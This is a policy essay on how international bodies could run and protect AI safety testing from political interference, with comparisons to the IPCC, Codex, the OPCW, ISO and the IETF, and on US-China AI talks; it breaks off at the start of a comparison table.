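In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, complained a week after the report's publication that the panel had smoothed over disagreement it had a mandate to document. In February, Britain had asked the panel's members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for such a procedure in July.

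They also worried about money and staff. The report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund but doesn't give amounts or conditions. Members had disclosed their interests when they were nominated, but the panel had not published the declarations. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to be similarly open. The IPCC keeps its authors' disclosure forms confidential and has a committee review them.

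Like Tucker and colleagues, governments had concerns about the secretariat. Oweke says that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it, since that office has its own stake in AI policy, and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway. As a partial safeguard, which Tucker and colleagues do not mention, the staff who help with editing and drafting answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administrative matters.

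The resolution gives governments no power to filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, and the members state that they had full discretion over the content. Tucker and colleagues are therefore less convincing when they call it unclear whether governments can do this. Governments can still influence the panel through appointments, funding and renewal, but these work more slowly and don't let them delete a sentence from a report.

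The most important criticism for AI testing is that the panel relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Experts can be independent of every government and still have only the evidence that companies choose to release.

### Ownership against control

The case for government approval is that it gives states a stake in the findings. If a delegation has accepted a sentence about rising temperatures, its minister cannot easily call that sentence foreign propaganda at the next negotiation. IPCC reports helped persuade governments to aim to limit warming to 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement, and international courts have cited them. No AI assessment has had comparable influence, though the IPCC has had more than thirty years to build its influence.

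A government can also use the same procedure to weaken or delay a finding. Pouget and colleagues note accusations that the IPCC has understated climate risks for the sake of political compromise. Independent writers avoid that danger, but a government can ignore a text it never agreed to without consequence. The American vote against the UN panel shows how easy this is. Approval does not bind a country for long either, because its next government may reject what the last one accepted.

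Some arrangements fall between full government approval and none. In IPBES, governments help set the scope of an assessment and approve its summary, but usually in less detail than in the IPCC. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council review the UN panel's annual report and add notes to it. By then, working groups would already have published their shorter reports as preliminary drafts, so critics would have much less to gain from trying to suppress a finding.

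Pouget and colleagues would instead divide the job between two bodies. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and governments would help write it, as they do in the IPCC. A separate body would publish a quick annual assessment of advanced AI, led by independent scientists. They considered the Network, the OECD and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, as possible hosts for this assessment. The two bodies could share advisers and events, but each would control its own text.

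Governments took only part of this advice. There are now two reports, but scientists control both, and nobody has set up the slower process in which governments would negotiate a shared text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN panel might dilute the discussion of risk and still lose the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The preliminary report did discuss severe risks, and Tucker and colleagues thought it gave them too much space. So far, the warning about legitimacy looks more accurate than the one about diluting risk.

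The two reports are also less separate than they seem. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for some of its main points, including the dilemma policymakers face when evidence arrives too late. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw international forums converging on a common list of AI risks, partly because of these two reports. Some of that convergence probably comes from forums hearing the same group of experts through both reports.

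### When the finding names a company

Suppose a forum's evaluators find that an American company's model gives useful help with a cyberattack in 30 of 100 attempts, and a Chinese company's model in 10 of 100. If governments had to approve the summary, the American delegation might propose reporting only that leading models helped in 20% of attempts. That figure would be accurate, but it would not help anyone decide which model to allow into a hospital. The Chinese delegation might agree because its own company could do worse next time. Governments in Berlin did much the same with the emissions figures, and the Network's members did not name the models in their agent exercise.

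The IPCC can survive such cuts because the detail remains in its chapters and the basic science changes slowly. A test report on one model may be only a few pages long, and removing the comparison leaves little else. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software task that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for five years, the shortest an IPCC cycle usually takes, the tasks would become roughly 400 to 33,000 times longer. Five years is too long to rely on such a trend, but a procedure designed for climate science is plainly too slow for AI.

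The Safety Report's arrangement, with some additions, suits test results best. Evaluators would write the report and keep the final say. The developer and its government would have a short fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out errors in a draft. The evaluators would correct any real mistakes and publish on a date set before the test, with the government's reply attached. If the evaluators disagreed among themselves, they would print both interpretations and say who held each.

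Security-sensitive material needs a separate rule. A government may have a good reason to keep a working attack method unpublished, but it could also cite security to veto findings that pose no such risk. One solution is to let a reviewer from outside that government decide what to withhold, and to mark each omission in the text. The reviewer should rarely need to withhold test scores.

This arrangement leaves the home government with one strong threat, which is to deny the evaluators the company's next model. Evaluators who expect that may soften their wording before any official asks. The threat matters only for models that a company keeps on its own servers. The forum could reduce it by having governments agree in advance on access for a series of tests, so that they do not renegotiate access after one bad result.

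Governments could still negotiate a joint statement about what the result means and how they intend to respond. It would have to be legally separate from the evaluators' report, as the Antalya Pact was from the other climate decisions.

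## Do bodies that vote, or settle for rough consensus, protect technical work better?

Even if evaluators can publish without governments' approval, a forum still has to decide what they test, which methods they use and who funds the work. Under consensus, one member can block any of these decisions. Some international bodies avoid this by voting, and others let a chair set aside an objection that participants have answered.

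### A pig drug and a margin of two votes

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards on behalf of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). It adopts dozens of them each year by consensus (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*). Its best-known vote was about ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Meat exporters such as the United States, Canada and Brazil wanted an international limit on residues of the drug, which would make their meat easier to sell abroad. The European Union and China opposed the limit.

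Codex keeps scientific advice separate from the decision. JECFA, a committee of independent experts, assesses whether a drug is safe and recommends limits. Governments then decide in the Commission whether to adopt those limits, and may consider other factors, such as what consumers want.

JECFA set a safe daily intake for ractopamine in 2004 and confirmed it in 2006. In 2010 it examined new pig studies submitted by China, stood by its limits, and estimated that people would take in about half of the safe amount. The official record of the 2011 session, reproduced by the University of Reading (2011), shows why this did not settle the matter. China was worried about pig lungs, which the limits did not cover. The EU relied on its own food safety agency, which had found the data insufficient. JECFA's secretariat replied that the EU agency had reviewed only JECFA's published evaluation, not the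 original data.

Codex's rules allow a vote only after members have made every effort to reach consensus, so in 2011 members first voted on whether to hold a vote, and decided against it. They held the vote in 2012.

| Year and drug | Question | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, ractopamine | Vote on the limits at this session? | 59 | 68 | 9 |
| 2012, ractopamine | Vote on the limits at this session? | 68 | 64 | Not reported |
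| 2012, ractopamine | Adopt the limits? | 69 | 67 | 7 |
| 2023, zilpaterol | Move the limits to the final stage? | 86 | 51 | 11 |
| 2023, zilpaterol | Adopt the limits? | 88 | 49 | 11 |

If one supporter had changed sides in 2012, the vote would have been a tie and the limits would have failed. The ballot was secret, so nobody knows for certain which governments decided the outcome.

JECFA's assessment was the same after the 2011 defeat as after the 2012 victory, because governments voted only on whether to turn the assessment into a standard.

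The standard was not widely accepted. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) lists reservations from the EU and eight other countries. The EU kept its ban on meat from treated animals. China has continued to require certificates that American pork is free of the drug, according to the Meat Institute, an American industry group. Delegates had warned in 2011 that China and the EU together produced 70% of the world's pork.

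The exporters still gained something, because world trade rules presume that a national food safety measure is lawful if it follows a Codex standard. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* predicted that the United States and others would find it easier to challenge foreign bans. This may also explain why governments fought so hard over a voluntary standard.

### The drug that opponents did not want tested

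At the same 2012 session, the EU and others objected to adding zilpaterol, another growth drug, to JECFA's list for evaluation. They argued that an assessment would waste time and money because the EU would block consensus on any limits. The American delegation replied that governments should not judge a drug before the scientists had. An FAO lawyer advised that drugs that met the criteria had always gone on the list, and the Commission added zilpaterol.

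The EU pursued the idea further in the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a set of draft conclusions proposing that Codex avoid or abandon work early when members clearly could not agree. The draft argued, fairly, that adopting a standard by a slim majority undermines its credibility. But its proposal would have let a government block research whose likely findings it disliked. In an AI forum, a similar rule would let a government stop a test by announcing in advance that it would reject the result.

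JECFA did evaluate zilpaterol, and the limits came to the Commission in 2022 and 2023. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) describes how the chair, Steve Wearne of Britain, handled them. He first asked members to confirm that JECFA's assessment was a sound basis for limits. After they did, he opened the debate about everything else. China, Russia and the EU still opposed the limits, but the meeting had already agreed on the science, so their opposition was plainly about policy.

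An AI forum could copy Wearne's order of business without giving anything up. If members first confirmed that evaluators had measured a model's hacking ability properly, a government could still object to a proposed response, but would find it harder to present the objection as doubt about the measurement.

Codex did not make a habit of voting either. In 2023 members took all other decisions on standards by consensus, including 426 limits for pesticide residues, though some recorded reservations. Codex does well on the four tests of insulation: it meets, its experts keep working, governments do not edit the experts' assessments, and the countries that lost the votes are still members. But it could not make those countries follow the standard.

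### The vote to name who used chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 members and oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors could establish whether someone had used these weapons in Syria, but not who. A joint investigation with the UN identified those responsible until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

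Britain and its allies took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Members are supposed to seek consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide. At a special session in June 2018, they voted even on the agenda, which passed by 98 to 9. They rejected five amendments and then adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Another 26 states abstained, according to McLeish in *Chemical weapons*.

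The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) told the organisation's permanent staff to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. It condemned Syria for four attacks that the joint investigation had already attributed to it. For the rest, members voted to investigate and left the findings to the staff. By contrast, the ILO's conference condemned Israel by majority vote in 1974 before any investigation. A majority can abuse experts as easily as a single government can, so it matters whether members vote to begin an inquiry or on its conclusion.

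In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), Russia's delegate expressed "categorical disagreement" and objected to the "politicisation" of the OPCW. The losing side then contested the budget, which members had usually agreed by consensus. In October the OPCW's Executive Council backed the budget by 27 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, one vote short of two-thirds of its 41 members. The full conference passed it in November, in the first budget vote in the organisation's history, according to The Moscow Times (2018). A review conference that began the same week ended without an agreed report.

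| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Let the staff name perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 |
| November 2018 | Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 |
| April 2021 | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | 34 |
| Late 2023 | Budget for 2024 and 2025 | 98 | 8 | 21 |
| Late 2023 | Further measures on Syria | 69 | 10 | 45 |

FDD (2024), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, says that between 2018 and 2023 Russia tried less and less often to obstruct business by forcing recorded votes, and that obstruction declined further after members suspended Syria's voting rights. The budget votes look less encouraging, because opposition fell from 27 votes to 8 but support did not grow. More states abstained, and the number that were absent or did not vote rose from 49 to 66. Many governments seem to have tired of the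 dispute rather than changed their minds. The 2023 measures on Syria passed with votes from only 36% of members.

Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW until July 2018, was more pessimistic. After Syria's suspension, he wrote in an article on EA WorldView that the divisions over Syria had worsened.

### What happened to the OPCW's technical staff

The staff gained a team of about ten specialists to investigate attacks. In April 2021 the team blamed Syria for an attack on the town of Saraqib, and nine days later members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. Syria, Russia and China could not stop the staff from publishing, though Arms Control Today's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria called the team "illegitimate", Russia dismissed its report as flawed, and China said the work went beyond the treaty.

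It is not clear that keeping to consensus would have made the inspectors safer, because the OPCW's staff were already under pressure before the vote. Ten weeks earlier, on 13 April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught Russian military officers near the organisation's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

The OPCW continued work that did not involve assigning blame, such as verifying the destruction of old stockpiles. Six days after the June vote, its scientific advisers delivered a report on new types of nerve agent, the kind used in the attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Members could not agree on who had used chemical weapons, but in November 2019 they agreed by consensus to add such agents to the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, based on one Western and one Russian proposal.

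The OPCW therefore passes the four tests, at least up to 2023, though its record on participation by rival states is mixed. Russia and China stayed, as did Syria without a vote, but all three rejected the body's most important findings. The seismologists achieved more when teams in Moscow and Arlington analysed the same earthquakes.

### Objections that need an answer

Standards bodies have rules that fall between a vote and a veto. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". ISO also requires the process to try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity.

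An objector must therefore persist, raise something that matters, and represent more than a fringe. Under ISO's directives, sustained opposition is not a right of veto, because committees have to address it but do not have to satisfy the objector.

National bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical reasons do not count. In a forum of ten members that all voted, it would take three to block a draft.

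Under these thresholds, the 2018 decision on chemical weapons would still have passed, since 23% of the votes cast were against it. The Codex standards for both drugs would have failed, with 49% against ractopamine and 36% against zilpaterol. ISO's rule prevents one hostile government from blocking a text, though a large bloc still can. It also leaves fewer outvoted members with a reason to ignore the result.

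Requiring technical reasons for a negative vote is attractive in an AI forum, because a delegation could not vote down a testing method simply to protest against export controls. But the delegation could still look for a technical reason to give for its vote. Russia's objections to toothfish limits in the Antarctic commission were statistical, and several were sensible, so they would have counted under such a rule.

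The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, goes further and makes decisions without formal votes. Anyone may join its working groups, and participants speak for themselves rather than for a company or country. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains how a chair should recognise rough consensus. A group has reached it when it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated them all.

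When someone objects, the chair asks for the technical reason. The group then considers whether the objection is right and, if so, whether the flaw is serious enough to change the design. If the group has good reasons to accept the flaw, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees. If nobody can answer the objection, there is no consensus, even when a hundred people are in favour and only a handful against. Likewise, a hundred people who turn up to oppose a proposal without a new argument do not defeat it.

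At meetings, IETF chairs often ask people to hum for or against a proposal. RFC 7282 treats the hum as a way to find disagreements, not to count votes. It also warns against winning over an objector with an unrelated concession, as diplomats routinely do. Anyone who thinks a chair has judged wrongly can appeal.

The Llama pilot shows how this could work for AI tests. If a Chinese engineer objected that a British score was too low because the software had cut off long answers, the institutes could raise the length limit and rerun the test. If the score stayed the same, they would have answered the objection, and the chair could move on even if the engineer's government was unhappy. But a rerun could not settle an objection that a prompt offends national values.

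The IETF has passed at least one text that was awkward for a powerful government. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, it declared that pervasive monitoring is a technical attack and that designers should try to make it harder. No state could block the text, because states have no seat at the IETF. For the same reason, governments may not accept this model for tests of their own companies' systems. Unlike an engineer who attends as an individual, an official instructed to object cannot say that a good argument has changed her mind.

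### AI testing at ISO and the International Telecommunication Union

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes it as the most established body in the field. National delegations have equal votes on the committee, which has published texts on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management.

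SC 42 is slow, and ISO usually revises a standard only every five years, though a committee can start sooner. A standard that named particular benchmarks would soon be out of date. One on how to document a test or report uncertainty could last longer, and it would cover much the same ground as the Network's guidance, but with China taking part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* similarly suggests that the United States and China could agree on process standards, such as how to respond to an incident, but it leaves safety thresholds for frontier AI to like-minded governments.

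A study group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, also develops benchmarks, and a workshop in Geneva in July 2026 built on that work, as Tanner and colleagues report. At the same summit, a Chinese research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks.

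Critics often claim that national or company blocs steer the drafting in such bodies, and there is some support for this claim in the ITU's case. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* cites an earlier criticism that the ITU's procedures were too weak to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies had left as a result.

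The case against SC 42 is more circumstantial. It acts on proposals from its members, so countries and companies that can pay people to write proposals have more influence over what it works on. A multinational company could also have employees in several national delegations. But this influence is hard to distinguish from doing most of the work, as it was with the American drafts in the Network. To prove that a bloc had steered a text, a critic would need to know who wrote each clause and whose objections failed, and ISO does not publish its working drafts.

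Governments and companies can also draft standards elsewhere. Europe's standards bodies approved the first standard from their own joint AI committee in 2026. Anonymous participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. A voting body could plausibly fail this way, with each side writing its own standard, even if nobody vetoed anything.

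The four tests fit these bodies only loosely, because the bodies write methods rather than run joint evaluations. SC 42 keeps meeting and publishing with both American and Chinese delegations present, although export controls have sometimes interrupted this kind of work. The ITU also keeps meeting, but American companies have left, which weakens its record on participation.

### Do outvoted governments leave?

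The usual objection to voting is that it protects the technical work but drives away governments that lose. This does sometimes happen. The United States left the ILO after a series of defeats, though its trade unions had a lot to do with the timing. In the Codex and OPCW cases, the losing governments stayed but ignored the results.

Countries that lost votes in older bodies had good reasons to stay. Codex standards affect trade disputes whether or not a country helps to write them, and the chemical weapons treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. A new AI testing forum would give countries much less reason to stay. China could leave after losing a vote and give up little except some shared logs, at least until companies or regulators started to rely on the forum's results. The evidence from older bodies therefore probably understates the risk that a country would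 leave a new one after losing a vote.

When a government ignores a result, the harm depends on what the result is for. A residue limit does little for pork exporters if the largest markets keep their bans. A test score is useful to a hospital in Kenya or a regulator in Brazil even if the developer's own government disputes it. But an outvoted government could stay in the forum and refuse access to its companies' next models.

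Voting would therefore be most useful for tests that members can run without the outvoted government's help, such as those on open-weight models. Members would also need to be able to vote on funding. When Russia and its allies lost the vote in June 2018, they opposed the budget lines for the new investigations, but the work went ahead because members could vote on those too. If an AI forum could approve a test by majority but needed consensus to fund it, the outvoted government could still block the test by rejecting the budget.

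## Do smaller groups, two-country talks and unofficial meetings do better?

A government that loses a vote can stay in a forum and still refuse to cooperate. Governments can avoid such disputes by changing who takes part. Friendly governments can meet on their own, the two main rivals can talk alone, or scientists can meet without their governments.

### Should the Network admit China?

Leaving China out of the Network makes it easier for the members to share output logs, which the Llama teams needed to find their mistakes. The logs of a serious hacking test would show how to coax a model into attacking a computer system, and few American or British officials would give them to a Chinese state institute. Admitting China might also lead the United States to leave, since one reason its institute takes part is to counter authoritarian influence.

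The main argument for admitting China is that people believe a finding more readily when a rival confirms it. Suppose a health ministry in a third country thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese model has a serious flaw. It believes the Network's institutes would report a flaw in 90% of flawed Chinese models but also, through error or bias, in 30% of sound ones. If the institutes report a flaw, the ministry's estimate rises to 75%.

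To use invented numbers, a Chinese institute might admit to a flaw in only half of the flawed models and wrongly report one in 2% of the sound models. If it reports the same flaw, the ministry's estimate rises to about 99%, provided the institutes make their errors independently. The same reasoning applies to an American model that American evaluators have criticised.

Exclusion also makes the Network look like part of a wider contest. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Six of those ten countries also belong to the Network. The declaration covers infrastructure and technology protection rather than testing, but a Chinese official could understandably see the two groups as a single bloc.

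How much the Network gains from excluding China depends on how secret the work is. China's absence protected very little in the first two exercises, which used open-weight models. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for unreleased models and biological weapons.

### Membership by task

A tiered membership could reflect that difference. Adan and colleagues suggested associate status for China, which would put whole countries into tiers. Members could instead divide the work by type of test. Any institute willing to share its full logs could join tests of open-weight models and vote on how to run them, while a smaller group with security agreements would test closed models and dangerous capabilities.

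Britain did something similar at Bletchley, where a smaller group met on the second day. That was easier for one host to arrange at one summit than it would be for a permanent body. The body's members would have to decide which tests belonged in the inner group, and a government could get an embarrassing test moved there by calling it sensitive. China might also reject an inner group that excluded it from the most important work, particularly as it is setting up its own organisation in Shanghai.

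It is also unclear who would represent China. In February 2025, Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state institutes, so the Network would need to know which members could commit to sharing logs.

### Britain and the other middle powers

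Britain has been building a different like-minded group that depends less on Washington. In April 2026, its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The British institute had just tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments wanted to learn from that work.

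This would give Britain and its partners some insurance if the United States lost interest in the Network. A middle-power group can share staff and methods, but it still needs American companies to give it access to the strongest closed models. The British institute could test Mythos because it has agreements with American developers. Kendall herself said that the five American companies with the largest data centres control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI. She also insisted that the plan would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

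The middle powers have not agreed on a forum either. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a declaration proposing a global AI regulator under the UN. More than 20 countries signed, including Germany, Canada and Australia, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) ("More than 20 countries sign a declaration calling for global regulation"). France and Britain did not sign at first, and neither did the United States, China or India.

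The British prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia and works by consensus, so this would return the subject to the kind of forum that a small group is supposed to avoid.

### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is unusual because companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it alongside governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

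The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and recognised the Network's role in making methods and results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository, but did not say who decides what is sensitive.

Developers agreed to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut down their models. They also agreed to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence repeats the qualification with "as appropriate". The call sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

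Sources differ on how many governments signed the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Those three may have signed later, since the call was open to new endorsements. But Dutch officials may have listed who attended the meeting, because their list matches the leaders named in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) ("Macron brings together governments and technology companies"), plus France as host.

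The published texts differ too. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The omission may be a drafting slip, but a reluctant government would be most likely to question that word.

Between two and four of the Network's ten members, depending on which list is right, signed a text that relies on the Network. The companies' signatures may matter more, because companies control access to their models and some signed even though their own government did not. Evaluators could cite those signatures when they ask for access, but that would not help if the US government told a company to refuse.

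### From Geneva to the September summit

Two-country talks include the governments that like-minded groups leave out. American and Chinese officials held the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, according to China Radio's account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. China also objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The White House said afterwards that American officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Neither government announced any joint technical work.

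By September 2026 relations looked worse. The Trump administration had accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, and had threatened sanctions. Yet on 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks. China had complained about the restrictions in Geneva, but it did not hold up the alert system until it got an answer on chips. The governments were also holding trade talks, where Chinese officials could raise the subject instead.

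Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week produced an agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House described much the same plan but said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's official announcement kept the term "AI". Using different terms is unlikely to hinder a dialogue, but it would make a joint test report harder to write.

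An incident channel needs technical work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need technical staff to run the channel, perhaps from existing safety institutes, and a threshold for notifying each other.

Defining an incident is difficult because the two governments may want to be warned about different events. If an American company's agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, both have a reason to talk quickly, since China might otherwise mistake it for an attack. If a Chinese group steals an American model, only Washington has much interest in calling that an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined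 "incident" and who would sit at each end of the line.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November 2026, Bessent said the next round would go beyond alerts. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest the dialogue had come to the Network's work.

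Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, including Chinese customers' use of rented computing power in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The meeting between Xi and Trump brought no major breakthrough, though China's account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*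 (2026) reported that the two presidents disagreed publicly over how far that cooperation should go.

The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this as one of the trip's main achievements. Neither AsiaOne nor Global Times mentions an exchange of testing practices. Officials may have exchanged them privately, but neither government had announced a shared method, a joint test or a date for one. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

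The chip rules did not stop the AI talks, which is mildly encouraging, but the officials had no test under way that the dispute could have interrupted. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

### Two vetoes are still vetoes

Talks between two governments need fewer parties to agree than a larger forum does. If each member independently objects to 5% of proposals, two members block about 10%, while ten block about 40%. But rivals object more often. If two rivals each independently object to 40% of proposals, they block 64%.

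When the countries in two-country talks fall out, nobody else can keep the talks going. China cut off direct military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and the two countries' leaders did not agree to restore them until late 2023. In the seismologists' group, more than 20 other countries could have kept working while Washington and Moscow were not speaking.

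The AI talks also depend heavily on the two presidents, who also discuss tariffs, drugs and Taiwan when they meet. This can help, because a president who wants a good summit may tell reluctant officials to agree to something. But either side can also offer technical cooperation as a small part of a larger bargain and withdraw it if the bargain fails.

### Why officials let others talk first

Unofficial meetings between rivals, which diplomats call "Track Two", usually take place at think tanks or universities. Former officials, scientists and company researchers attend in a personal capacity, so their remarks do not commit their governments. Many meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Most importantly, participants can leave without agreeing on anything.

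Each rule removes a reason for caution. A Chinese scientist can admit that a test worries her without being quoted in an American newspaper, and an American can say that an export control is hurting safety research without signalling a change of policy. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology who attended several such meetings in the summer of 2026, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people speak more candidly when they don't need a public consensus.

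Governments sometimes use unofficial meetings to try out ideas. Sarah Beran, a former White House official, said Americans had used them to float possible levels and topics for the suspended military talks before negotiating these officially. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits years of quiet discussion with preparing the 2024 agreement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

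Shanahan took part in such discussions, so he may overrate their influence. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, either, since neither wanted to let a machine make that decision. Unofficial talks probably work best when two governments want the same thing but neither wants to ask first.

### Scientists' statements and a research agenda

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao. The group first met in England in October 2023 and later met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Unlike many Track Two meetings, it publishes joint statements. Participants sign as individuals, so someone who disagrees can decline to sign without blocking the others.

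At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own. This went further than anything the two governments had agreed. But an evaluator would still need to know what counts as help with a weapon, how much help is too much, and how to test for it without publishing instructions for building one.

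The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came closer to the evaluators' work. It grew out of an April 2025 conference supported by the Singaporean government. The more than 100 participants included researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from competing AI companies. They divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The agenda calls for better measurement of AI risks and identifies areas where rivals would gain from sharing safety research.

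A research agenda is easier to agree on than a finding, because it can include every participant's preferred topic without embarrassing any company. Still, American and Chinese researchers who work from the same list of problems are more likely to produce results that others can compare.

Unofficial groups could also run some tests. A university in Beijing and one in Boston could download the same open-weight model, agree on the prompts and settings in advance, and publish both sets of scores with the logs. They would need to drop the Chatham House Rule for the data, because nobody can check a result without knowing who produced it and how, but they could still discuss what went wrong under the rule.

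Governments would still decide whether unofficial meetings led to official action. They can refuse visas, restrict the export of software or data, and discourage state employees from attending. A scientist at a government institute may also be cautious in a private meeting if she expects her employer to hear about it. Scott Kennedy, who runs Track Two talks at CSIS, told KPBS that these discussions can prepare the ground but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants said the Trump administration was engaging with them less than its predecessors had.

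### How the designs compare

No universal forum runs joint AI tests by consensus, so the last row of the table relies on the UN climate talks and the reports that governments approve for them.

| Design | Do meetings continue? | Do members run tests? | Are results safe from alteration? | Do rivals take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
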